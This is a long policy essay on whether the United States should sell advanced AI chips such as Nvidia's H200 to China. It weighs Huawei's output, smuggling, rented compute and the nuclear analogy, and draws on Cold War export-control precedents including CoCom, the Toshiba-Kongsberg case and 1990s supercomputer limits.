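Nvidia's Jensen Huang thinks such calculations miss the point, because China already has enough compute for the uses that Americans fear. A few days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Jensen Huang* that the company had trained the model on a "fairly mundane" amount of capacity, of a type "abundantly available in China". If Huawei's chips are slower, he says, Chinese companies can connect four or ten times as many, since they have plenty of electricity and empty, fully powered data centres. He considers these chips roughly equal to Nvidia's Hopper generation (which includes the H100 and H200), which developers used to train most of today's models. He also thinks that better algorithms have contributed more to AI than better hardware, and that China has half of the world's AI researchers.

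Patel, who said he was playing devil's advocate, denied that such a threshold exists. More compute lets a developer train a better model and run more copies of it, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. He also thought a lead of a few months was valuable. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company withheld the model from the public so that companies could repair their software first. If a Chinese developer had built such a model earlier, American companies might not have had time to make those repairs.

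CSIS gives Huang's position some support. It argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for a single developer to keep up. When it made its estimates, the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips, and CSIS believed China could match them and possibly keep pace as they grew to between 300,000 and 500,000. It expects concentrating chips this way to fail in the long run, because by 2030 a single leading model may need millions of chips.

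Huang may therefore be right about any fixed level of ability. China probably has enough chips to train a model like Mythos Preview, and better algorithms will reduce the compute needed. But defenders can prepare for what Mythos could do because they have already seen it. The greater danger is the first model to find flaws that nobody has repaired, and the compute needed to train that model keeps rising.

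Chinese companies can combine weaker chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who supports export controls, says government analysts assumed Huawei could do this without any loss of performance. But he argues that Huawei makes too few chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a 2025 interview, he compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and found that Nvidia's chip for late 2027 would be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. Huawei would have to make about 200 million chips to equal the seven or eight million he expected from Nvidia that year. Press reports at the time projected that Huawei would make 600,000 in 2026.

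Huawei has since moved faster than McGuire expected. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that the training version of its Ascend 960 will arrive nine months early, but that the company admits it cannot keep up with demand. Huawei is limiting deliveries abroad because it cannot satisfy its customers at home, according to a Reuters story summarised in Компьютерное Обозрение's *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026). Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips in its record year. CSIS's projection for 2024 and 2025 together comes close to that, but both estimates for 2025 alone are well under a million.

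China has an advantage in electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, think the vast new power supplies China is building could help it narrow the gap with the US. But power is of little use without chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. The site can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI equipment, but it has only about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. If China has empty data centres with power already connected, as Huang says, it could use imported chips almost at once, which would make a sale more valuable to it.

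According to Feith, leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have also publicly called limited access to advanced chips the main constraint on their plans. They may exaggerate to win subsidies or looser controls, but large orders for H200s suggest that the shortage is real. When Patel asked why Chinese companies would want Nvidia's chips if Huawei's could replace them, Huang replied that Nvidia's are better, mainly because they are easier to program. He added that customers without a better choice take what they can get. His answer implies that the sale would leave Chinese developers better off than they would be with Huawei's chips alone.

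As a rough estimate, if leading developers double their compute every six months, a rival that increases its own by 22% gains about seven weeks, and one that increases it by 50% gains three and a half months. This assumes that the rival uses the new chips as it uses its old ones and that nothing else holds it back. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a personal newsletter, puts the American lead at three to six months, perhaps growing to nine as Washington closes off other routes to American technology. On these figures, a million H200s could erase a large part of the lead, but not all of it.

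A few months can matter a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through AISI's hardest network, while the later GPT-6 Astra got through it in every completed run. But the time helps only those who use it to repair their systems, and many organisations need more than a few months to replace old software. Patel's argument therefore applies better to large technology companies, which got early access to Mythos, than to a hospital or a small water company.

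A rival can also catch up without more chips by using distillation, in which a developer sends large numbers of questions to someone else's model and trains its own on the answers. Feith says Chinese laboratories do this on a large scale with American models. The more they succeed, the fewer chips they need to reach a given level of ability, and the less a refusal to sell them chips delays them. They would still need chips to run the finished model for many users.

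### Smuggled and rented chips

The effect of a legal sale depends on what Chinese companies could get anyway. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Trade statistics offer a partial check on this estimate. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

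Rented capacity may be larger still. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, says Chinese companies have remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100s this year and are forecast to have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. With this year's rented capacity added to the two million H100-equivalents inside China, a million H200s would increase the total by a third instead of a half. The 2027 forecast appeared in October, before Washington began requiring licences for large rentals abroad, so it may now be too high.

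Supporters of sales can cite these figures as evidence that a ban keeps out fewer chips than it appears to. If Chinese companies bought licensed H200s in place of smuggled ones, China's supply would grow by less than the number sold, and Washington would at least know who the first buyer was. This argument holds only to the extent that legal chips replace the others, and companies short of compute would be more likely to keep all their sources. A government can also try to reduce smuggling and rental directly, while a chip it has licensed for sale will run in China for years.

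### Did the controls speed up Huawei?

Huang told Patel that the restrictions had "accelerated" China's chip industry by forcing its AI companies to work with Chinese hardware. As evidence, he cited Huawei's record year, the stock market listings of several Chinese chip companies and Nvidia's loss of a once very large market share. The trend has continued, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect Chinese chips to take nearly the whole market. Deng attributes Nvidia's retreat to both geopolitics and Beijing's push for self-reliance, so American policy is only part of the cause.

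Feith argues that the controls have slowed Huawei down. China built its solar, battery, electric car and high-speed rail industries without comparable American restrictions, which suggests that it would have pursued its own chips anyway. In his view, relaxing the controls would only help it do so. Huawei's history supports him on the quality of its chips. McGuire recounts that in 2019 Huawei designed what was on paper the most powerful AI chip in the world, and TSMC made it. After the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, he says, the company produced no more AI chips until 2024, and its 2024 chip was substantially worse than Nvidia's.

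Export controls have almost certainly increased Huawei's share of the Chinese market and given its customers a reason to help improve its software. They have also denied Huawei the best factories and memory, which limits how many chips it can make and how good they are. Production matters more than market share for the military balance in the next few years. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

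The longer term is harder to judge. CSIS warns against assuming that China must follow the same path as its rivals, noting that the country came to dominate electric cars without first mastering petrol engines. SMIC has already made chips that experts thought were beyond its equipment. If Chinese engineers find a way to do without the machines they lack, Huawei's revenue from the market that American policy left to it will have helped pay for that work. Nobody can observe what Huawei would have done without the controls, but the evidence so far supports Feith's claim about output and Huang's claim about motive.

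Huang is more concerned that AI models will come to run best on Chinese hardware. Chinese developers publish many of the world's freely available models, and if they design them for Huawei's chips, customers in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia may buy those chips too. Patel doubted this, since American developers already run their models on several kinds of chip and Tesla's sales in China did not stop Chinese carmakers from competing. Huang answered that software makes switching chips much harder than switching cars. DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, which gives his argument some support. But Huawei would need chips to export to win those customers, and it cannot currently meet demand in China.

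### Capping total compute

If every added chip helps a little, a government that wants some sales could limit the total, as Phillips-Robins and Tan propose, taking the decision to export as given. They note that until 2022 American policy generally aimed to stay one or two generations ahead in important technologies. The Biden administration aimed instead to keep "as large of a lead as possible", and the second Trump administration has gone back to selling chips some distance behind the best. Phillips-Robins and Tan think a lead measured in generations protects too little. An older American chip can still be better than anything China makes, and enough older chips can do the work of newer ones.

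They propose two limits. First, the United States would sell only chips that match those China already makes in large numbers. The H200 would probably fail this test, because it has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C. Second, the United States would sell few enough chips to keep American compute at about eight or nine times China's, slightly below their estimate of the current ratio. John Moolenaar, a Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants a stricter rule that would stop all sales whenever the ratio fell below 10 to 1.

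Suppose the United States has 20 million H100-equivalents and China two million, a ratio of 10 to 1. Selling China about 220,000 more would lower the ratio to 9 to 1. Selling 500,000 would lower it to 8 to 1, a million to less than 7 to 1, and two million to 5 to 1. The present rule would therefore allow much more than Phillips-Robins and Tan think wise, while Moolenaar's would allow nothing until the United States had built more data centres. Under his rule, if the United States added five million, China could add half a million, including chips made by Huawei or smuggled in.

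The main difficulty is that nobody knows the ratio well enough. In the same example, replacing Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling with its lowest would raise the ratio to about 12 to 1, and using its highest would lower it to about 7 to 1. That uncertainty is greater than the adjustment Phillips-Robins and Tan recommend. Moolenaar proposes that the intelligence agencies produce an estimate each year, but Phillips-Robins and Tan point out that the agencies are not set up for commercial work and that one mistake would affect a year's orders. Chips last for several years, so the effects would continue after the mistake was corrected. Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest a cautious ratio if the greater worry is helping China too much, and a looser one if it is hurting American companies without improving security.

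A cap would limit how many copies of a model Chinese users could run more than it would limit training. China could still concentrate its chips in one large training project, as CSIS expects it to do, and the overall ratio would hardly affect the result. The cap counts chips inside China, so it would miss the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad unless the government added that to the total.

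## Is selling AI chips like selling nuclear weapons or enriched uranium?

On 20 January 2026, a week after the Commerce Department opened the way for H200 sales to China, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, called the decision "crazy" in an interview in Davos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) reports that he compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. International Business Times UK (2026) quotes him hedging the comparison ("a bit like, I don't know") and imagining the seller bragging that Boeing had made the casing. He said he was criticising the policy, not individuals. SiliconANGLE (2026) also quotes his practical reason, which was that the United States is "many years ahead of China" in making chips, so selling them would be a big mistake.

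In April 2026 Patel repeated the remark to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who called the comparison "lunacy". Patel then made a milder comparison, saying that compute is like enriched uranium, which has good and bad uses but which the United States still doesn't want to send to other countries. Huang called this "a lousy analogy" and said that Nvidia sells "a chip that they can make themselves". He thought the same reasoning would also count against selling ordinary processors, memory and even electricity. To address the risk of cyberattacks, he said, Americans should talk to Chinese researchers and to other governments about what not to use AI for. Patel conceded that a chip is not a nuclear weapon, but maintained that it "enables a weapon of a kind".

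Both executives have money at stake. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, who would be stronger with more chips. It also needs chips, and though it mostly uses Google's and Amazon's designs, according to Patel, these compete with Nvidia's for scarce manufacturing capacity and memory. But Amodei was criticising one of his own backers. eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans in November 2025 to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic.

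Nvidia has lost most of a large market in China. Huang complained to Patel that Washington had given that market up "for the benefit of one company", apparently meaning Anthropic. In September 2026 he said that AI fears were designed to generate cybersecurity business, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). These interests are a good reason to check each man's factual claims, but they don't settle whether a chip resembles uranium.

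Two of Huang's replies are weaker than they sound. Tom's Hardware quotes him saying that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics processors and that he recommends them to his own family, whereas he recommends atomic bombs to nobody. Most of those people presumably own gaming cards, which the American rules exempt, while the dispute is about data centres with tens of thousands of H200s. Huang also points out that China can make its own chips, but North Korea makes its own nuclear weapons and nobody would sell it another for that reason. The importance of a sale depends on how much it adds to what the buyer could make alone.

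### Chips as the fissile material of AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and states have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons largely by controlling it. Chips are the input to AI that officials can similarly count and stop at a border.

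The argument also depends on quantity. Hendrycks and colleagues write that compute largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences the yield of a bomb. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for a model and its performance on standard tests, and say this pattern has held as compute grew by a factor of 10¹⁵. A correlation over that range is good evidence that compute matters, but much weaker evidence that a country with 20% more chips will build a noticeably better model.

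In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) compare uranium and AI production stage by stage and draw a slightly different parallel. They liken a single chip to a centrifuge, the spinning machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Miners dig up uranium ore, mills turn it into a powder called yellowcake, and enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, the form that splits most readily. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, fuel for most power reactors 3% to 5%, and weapons material around 90%. In AI, factories make chips, and data centres use them to process data and train a model that may or may not be dangerous, so the data corresponds to the uranium.

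This is a better match, and a less comfortable one for sellers, since governments guard centrifuges more closely than reactor fuel. It also suggests a useful measure. Nuclear analysts speak of "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could enrich enough uranium for one weapon. The equivalent for AI would be the time a country needs to train one leading model:

time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second from each chip)

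Selling AI chips, like selling enrichment capacity, lets the buyer finish sooner. If China pooled about two million H100-equivalents, it would need 52 days for a leading training run, and adding a million H200s would cut that to 35 days. These figures rest on the same rough assumptions as the estimate of three and a half months for a million H200s, namely 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the run and 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second from each chip. No government could really take every chip away from its users, but the calculation illustrates how much time a sale could save.

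The amount of uranium needed for a bomb is fairly stable because it depends on physics, but the amount of compute needed for AI keeps changing. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. The FLOP needed for a leading AI model rise as developers compete, while the FLOP needed to reach any given level of ability fall as developers find better methods. A government can therefore keep a country from getting enough uranium for a bomb for decades, but it cannot keep a country from getting enough compute for a particular dangerous ability for that long.

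Supporters of a ban on sales to China should be careful in citing Hendrycks and colleagues, who mainly want to keep chips from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. They do give an example of smuggling to China through Singapore, but they treat China mainly as a fellow great power, which the United States should deter from seeking AI dominance and encourage to guard its own chips. They doubt that any superpower can be the only one with capable AI. Amodei's North Korea comparison obscures this distinction. Keeping a few thousand chips from a group that has none is ordinary non-proliferation, but supporters of keeping a million from a country that already has two million have to defend it as an attempt to preserve a lead.

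### Scarcity, manufacture and detection

Huang's remark about processors and electricity raises a fair question, because almost every industrial good helps a country's armed forces. Nuclear exporters have faced the same problem. A bomb programme needs steel and cement, but nobody tries to stop a country from buying them, since they are available everywhere and have many other uses. Exporters focused their controls on fissile material and the equipment for making it, because these were scarce and a bomb was impossible without them.

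Advanced AI chips are scarce in this sense, at least for now. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control with Russia before moving to technology policy, puts Huawei's output this year at about 4% of Nvidia's (*U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Council on Foreign Relations podcast, 2026). Epoch AI's estimate is similar. Huang disputes that China is short of chips. Much of the case for a ban depends on his being wrong, because if Chinese factories could soon supply whatever Chinese developers wanted, a ban would cost Nvidia revenue and achieve little else.

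Chips are also harder to make than enriched uranium. Pakistan and North Korea built centrifuge plants while they were poor, but no country can currently make a leading AI chip without foreign suppliers. McGuire names five companies that produce the vast majority of advanced chipmaking equipment: ASML, Applied Materials, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. Denying countries AI chips could therefore be more effective than the nuclear comparison suggests, if the controls also cover this equipment. A government that banned only chip sales would gain just a few years, because a country that can buy the equipment will eventually be able to make the chips.

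Uranium is radioactive, and inspectors can identify its exact composition from its emissions. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips have no such emissions, which makes them harder to find at ports and borders. Smuggling estimates support this. Governments would treat the disappearance of 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as an emergency, yet smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of AI chips into China.

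AI chips in use can be easier to find than a uranium enrichment plant, because a large data centre is hard to hide. A centrifuge plant needs far less space and electricity, and Iran put one inside a mountain. Unlike uranium, a chip can also carry a serial number and software that reports its location. A seller should still put little trust in a buyer's promise about where each chip will go, but a limit on very large data centres may be easier to enforce.

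### Civilian use, and what happens after the sale

Countries do send each other enriched uranium, contrary to what Patel suggested. Electricity companies buy it on an international market, and for many years American ones bought part of their supply from Russia. The trade is possible because reactor fuel isn't enriched enough for a bomb, and because inspectors can check whether the buyer is enriching it further. So even if chips were exactly like uranium, the analogy would support selling some kinds under supervision and withholding others.

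But chips have no equivalent of low enrichment. Sastry and colleagues note that both goods can be quantified, chips by measures such as operations per watt and uranium by its share of uranium-235. You can infer a good deal about a country's purpose from its enrichment level, since there are very few civilian reasons to enrich to 90%. A chip's speed, however, does not separate military buyers from civilian ones.

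Nvidia's H20 was perhaps the closest chip equivalent of low-enriched uranium, since it suited inference better than training. But that compromise is less reassuring when a finished model can break into a company's network, because running the model requires only inference. No chip is safe in the way that reactor fuel is, so a ban would also stop harmless business, and its supporters have to count that against it.

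A reactor uses up its fuel over several years and then needs more, so the supplier keeps some influence. A chip, like a centrifuge, can do one job after another. This matters for the argument that Washington could sell now and stop later if Chinese AI became too dangerous. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that stopping exports would take a few years to have its full effect, because the chips already delivered would keep running. Renting out chips is easier to reverse than selling them, because an American cloud company could cut off a Chinese customer at once, if it knew who the customer was.

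Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so uranium that a country enriched in the 1960s is still dangerous today. Chips become outdated much faster. If the compute needed to train a leading model doubles every six months, it will be 16 times as large in two years. The three million chips that could train a leading model in 35 days would then need about a year and a half. McGuire thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China may not have enough compute to train a leading model in a reasonable time unless other countries sell it more.

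But an old chip can become more dangerous. An H200 will run better models in 2028 than it does now, because developers will have learned to do more with the same amount of computation. Sastry and colleagues expect this to make chip controls less effective over time, and suggest that controls may affect when people get a dangerous ability more than whether they get it. A ban on selling chips to China would therefore need a plan for using the time it gains, such as repairing software before more attackers can exploit it. The ban would also need frequent revision, and Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such rules at least once a year.

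### Copying a model, and getting from a chip to a catastrophe

A trained AI model is a file that a company can copy as often as it likes, whereas each nuclear bomb needs its own supply of fissile material. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to publishing a model's weights. Someone who downloads a model skips the training, which is the most expensive part of the work, but a government that obtains a bomb design still has to find the uranium, and many have failed at that stage.

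Hendrycks and colleagues worry about this too and propose an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model as skilled as an expert virologist. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a recent hack in Mexico. Anthropic and OpenAI shut off access when they discovered that the attackers were using their models. They could not have done so if the attackers had been running a downloaded model on their own computers.

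The case for controlling chips to prevent terrorism is weaker because AI models can be copied. A small group doesn't need to train a model if a Chinese or American company has published a good one, and a few rented chips may be enough to run it. Controls on publishing dangerous models would do more to stop such a group than a ban on selling H200s. Chips still matter for slowing a rival state, which could use them to train a new model first and to run many copies of it.

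A finished nuclear weapon can destroy a city on the day someone uses it. The owner of enriched uranium still has to build the weapon. A chip is even further from causing harm, since its owner also needs thousands of other chips, a capable model and an unprepared target. The same model can help defenders, as Claude Mythos Preview did. A nuclear weapon can deter an attack, but it cannot make a city less vulnerable to other bombs.

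Amodei's version of the comparison is least convincing on quantity. Selling even one nuclear weapon would be too dangerous, but the danger of selling chips like the H200 depends on how many are sold, which is why Phillips-Robins and Tan propose a cap on the total.

Indirect harm can still be very large. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might one day locate nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, threatening a country's ability to retaliate. Chips would then affect the nuclear balance itself. But this is speculation about future systems, and they don't estimate how much closer a million H200s would bring those systems. The evidence on cyberattacks is much firmer, but that danger, though serious, is unlike the immediate destruction of a city.

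### What researchers have learned from the nuclear comparison

The argument over chips is part of a larger body of work that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works and sorts them by the problem they address: the early years of a powerful technology, international security, international agreements, and safety rules at home. Most justify the comparison by pointing out that both technologies are dual-use, have great strategic value and could cause very large-scale harm. They also agree on many of the differences. AI is largely software, progresses faster, comes mainly from private companies and is harder to monitor. No event comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima has convinced governments that they face the same danger.

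Hatz nevertheless finds the comparison useful, even if AI and nuclear technology aren't very similar. It gives researchers concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how rivals behave, and examples of failed policies to avoid. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once considered equally ambitious ones. Differences can be informative too, such as when researchers conclude that a method for inspecting nuclear sites would not work on software and turn to chips instead.

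The way Hatz selected the works probably favours this conclusion. The review includes only studies that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and leaves out those that discuss the comparison without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory. People who think the comparison is worthless are unlikely to write such studies. The review also doesn't test whether any of the lessons would work in practice, which would be hard because nuclear weapons were invented only once.

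"Chips for Peace", by Cullen O'Keefe, is one of the reviewed works that bear directly on chip sales. It proposes that participating countries regulate their most advanced AI, share the benefits widely and restrict outside countries' access to chips. Unlike a ban aimed at one rival, this plan would let an outsider get the chips by accepting the rules. Hatz also reports the criticism that such clubs of advanced countries may widen the gap between countries with the technology and those without it, as many governments say the nuclear system has done. In another of the reviewed works, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues warn that a rival will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. A ban on chip sales could still be effective, but for this reason China is unlikely ever to regard it as a shared safety measure.

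### What each side would still have to show

Despite these differences, part of the nuclear comparison holds. Large numbers of advanced AI chips are a scarce means of production, closer to centrifuges than to bombs. They affect how soon a country can train a leading model and how many copies it can run, and few suppliers can provide them. A government therefore has good reason to check who is buying chips in bulk, and sometimes to block the sale. This justifies export licences and serious enforcement, but it doesn't by itself justify refusing every sale to China.

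To justify a complete ban, Amodei and those who agree with him would need to show that a sale of a given size would give China a dangerous ability appreciably sooner, and that the United States and its allies would use the time gained by a ban to protect themselves. They would also need to explain why selling fewer chips, or only renting them to Chinese companies, would be nearly as risky. The comparison with North Korea leaves out these questions because nobody needs to ask them about a nuclear weapon.

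Huang's case would be much stronger if he had better figures to show that licensed H200s would mostly replace chips that Chinese companies would otherwise make, smuggle or rent, and so add little to their total. Large Chinese orders and Huawei's inability to meet demand suggest the opposite. If he accepts that sales would add to China's compute, as he did at one point with Patel ("So what?"), he needs to show that keeping Chinese developers on American technology is worth the risk. His proposal for dialogue is also incomplete, since a promise not to use AI for cyberattacks is of little use unless each country can tell whether the other is keeping it.

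## What happened when other strategic technologies were sold or withheld?

Machine tools, computers, satellites and encryption software are closer precedents for AI chips than uranium is. Since the 1940s, Western governments have restricted sales of these technologies to their rivals while trying not to disrupt ordinary business. The embargo on the Soviet bloc probably helped preserve a Western lead of several years. But the United States largely dropped its encryption controls because anyone could get the software elsewhere.

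### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Japan and most NATO members joined. The members met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of goods, such as computers, telecoms equipment and metalworking machinery, that none of them would sell to communist countries without permission. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study that compares CoCom with the chip controls, describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement", kept informal because several governments did not want to advertise that they discriminated against Soviet trade. According to its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom had 17 members when it closed on 31 March 1994.

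Historians disagree about how well the CoCom embargo worked. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, estimated that they had helped give America a lead of two to five years in electronics. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet imports of technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, go further, writing that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". *Hard Then, Harder Now* is more sceptical, because the Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for four decades. Much of this disagreement is about what the embargo was meant to achieve, since it could delay particular Soviet weapons but could not stop a superpower from arming itself.

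The Soviets obtained a great deal of Western technology anyway. In 1963 the KGB set up a department to collect it, and by the early 1980s about a thousand agents were at work around the world, some 60 of them near Silicon Valley. John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said in 1982 that intelligence operations had supplied about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. The Pentagon calculated that these efforts had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. CoCom members also approved some sales of restricted goods. During the détente of the 1970s they asked for thousands of exceptions a year, and one American sale of precision grinding machines probably helped the Soviets make more accurate missiles.

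But the Soviet economy made poor use of the technology it got. Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee had all tried to get the same IBM computer. Factory managers had production quotas to meet, so installing unfamiliar equipment was a risk with little reward. Managers at one chemical plant made British suppliers change an instruction from "open valve A" to "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise". By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western factory, Western companies had moved on to newer technology.

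This makes CoCom a poor guide to how China would respond to the same controls. Chinese companies have repeatedly adopted foreign technology and improved it, and China now accounts for about 80% of the world's solar cell exports. If much of CoCom's effect came from Soviet inefficiency, similar controls on China should achieve less.

CoCom's lists also tended to grow. Its members agreed on a fairly narrow embargo in the 1960s, which *Hard Then, Harder Now* considers its most effective period. In 1976 the Pentagon's influential Bucy Report argued that Washington should worry less about finished products than about the knowledge needed to design and manufacture them. That was reasonable, but it gave officials far more to control, because the same knowledge underlies civilian and military goods. In the 1980s the Pentagon was still insisting on restricting personal computers that the Soviets could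 buy in ordinary shops around the world. American chip controls have grown similarly, from chips to memory, design software and chipmaking machines.

### A leak: Toshiba and Kongsberg

CoCom's best-known failure was Toshiba Machine's sale of eight machines to the Soviet Union. In April 1981 the Japanese company, in which Toshiba owned just over half the shares, agreed to sell four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and could shape a ship's propeller 30 feet across. Kongsberg, an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that controlled them. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four smaller machines for $10.7 million.

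CoCom banned exports of machine tools that could move along three or more axes at once, and the larger Toshiba machines had nine. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was selling a simpler two-axis model for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg described its equipment as spare parts, and the second set of machines was exported as drilling equipment. The Japanese and Norwegian governments approved the sales based on this paperwork. A shipyard used the machines to make smoother propellers, which helped Soviet submarines run more quietly.

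According to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), by a CIA officer who worked on the investigation, the United States first received intelligence about the sale in 1986, five years after the first contract. Japan rejected two American approaches before it admitted the violation in 1987. By then Norway's two-year time limit for prosecuting such offences was running out, and the police had charged only one of the eight people they investigated. Both countries then tightened their laws. The Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) credits Japan and Norway with real improvements and warns that mandatory American sanctions would make allies less willing to cooperate. Congress imposed sanctions anyway in 1988.

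Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a range to be of much use. Toshiba Machine was also not the only supplier, so nobody can say how much quieter its machines alone made the submarines. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* describes a Norwegian police report that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviets 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg's controls over ten years. Toshiba Machine had turned the Soviets down before, and reconsidered when it learned that a French company was selling them similar equipment.

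A few machine tools can serve a shipyard for decades, so even a small illegal sale mattered. Eight smuggled AI chips would make no difference to China, and chip controls can therefore tolerate far more cheating than CoCom could. But an exporter that misstates the product or the customer can still get a licence today, and the government may take years to find out.

### Supercomputers and the moving threshold

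The closest precedent for the chip rules is the American export controls on fast computers. In the 1990s exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to countries such as China, Russia and India. In January 1996 the limit was 7,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) for civilian customers and 2,000 for military ones. The Bureau of Export Administration (1999), as BIS was then called, raised the civilian limit to 12,300. A single limit of 28,000 replaced both in August 2000, and in January 2002 President George W. Bush announced a rise from 85,000 to 190,000. A single H100 can do about 5,000 times as many operations per second as that last limit, though at lower precision.

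GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, counts seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold rise in the limit. The limit doubled about every ten months, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled only about every two years, so officials were relaxing the control much faster than chips were improving.

One reason was that customers could join small computers together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that people had built clusters of ordinary, uncontrolled machines with a combined speed of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. The agency called the whole system ineffective. Government experts disagreed about whether a cluster was as good as a supercomputer. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory said clusters were harder to run than to build, and in 2001 a Pentagon analysis concluded they did not match a single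 fast machine. The State Department thought clusters had made effective control impossible.

The other reason was pressure from the industry. Before the 2002 increase, company representatives told officials that servers running at around 190,000 MTOPS would soon be widely available, and that foreign competitors would take the business unless the limit rose. The government did not check these claims. When GAO contacted the ten companies named as producers in the president's report, only one was making such a server. The higher limit also let countries buy computers they had struggled to build themselves. GAO's *Export Controls* records little evidence of foreign competition in 1998, when American manufacturers reported losing no sales to foreign rivals in the affected countries. Sellers' claims that China can easily get equivalent chips elsewhere deserve the same checking, as do ban supporters'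 claims that it cannot.

Chinese companies also use clustering to make up for weaker AI chips. But buyers in the 1990s could build a cluster from personal computers sold in every country, whereas Chinese companies are short of even the weaker AI chips. The chip rules also cover more than single machines, since the remote-access rule counts all the computing power in a data centre. The supercomputer controls failed partly because they measured the wrong thing, which officials can correct, and partly because the components were available everywhere, which is not yet true of AI chips.

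### India's own supercomputer

In the mid-1980s India tried to buy an American Cray supercomputer, saying it wanted to forecast the weather. The US government refused to sell the model India wanted, fearing it would also help design nuclear weapons and missiles, but later sold India a less powerful one. In 1988 the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, or C-DAC, to build supercomputers in India. C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India* says the target was a billion operations a second, and that the first machine, PARAM 8000, was ready in July 1991 after 300 person-years of work.

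People who think chip bans backfire often cite PARAM, which did result directly from the refusal. But Gary Milhollin, an American campaigner against the spread of nuclear weapons, argued that India's need to build its own computer vindicated the policy of making a Cray hard to get. India had spent years and scarce engineering talent on something it could otherwise have bought. In 1998 GAO still believed that Indian, Chinese and Russian supercomputers had limited capability.

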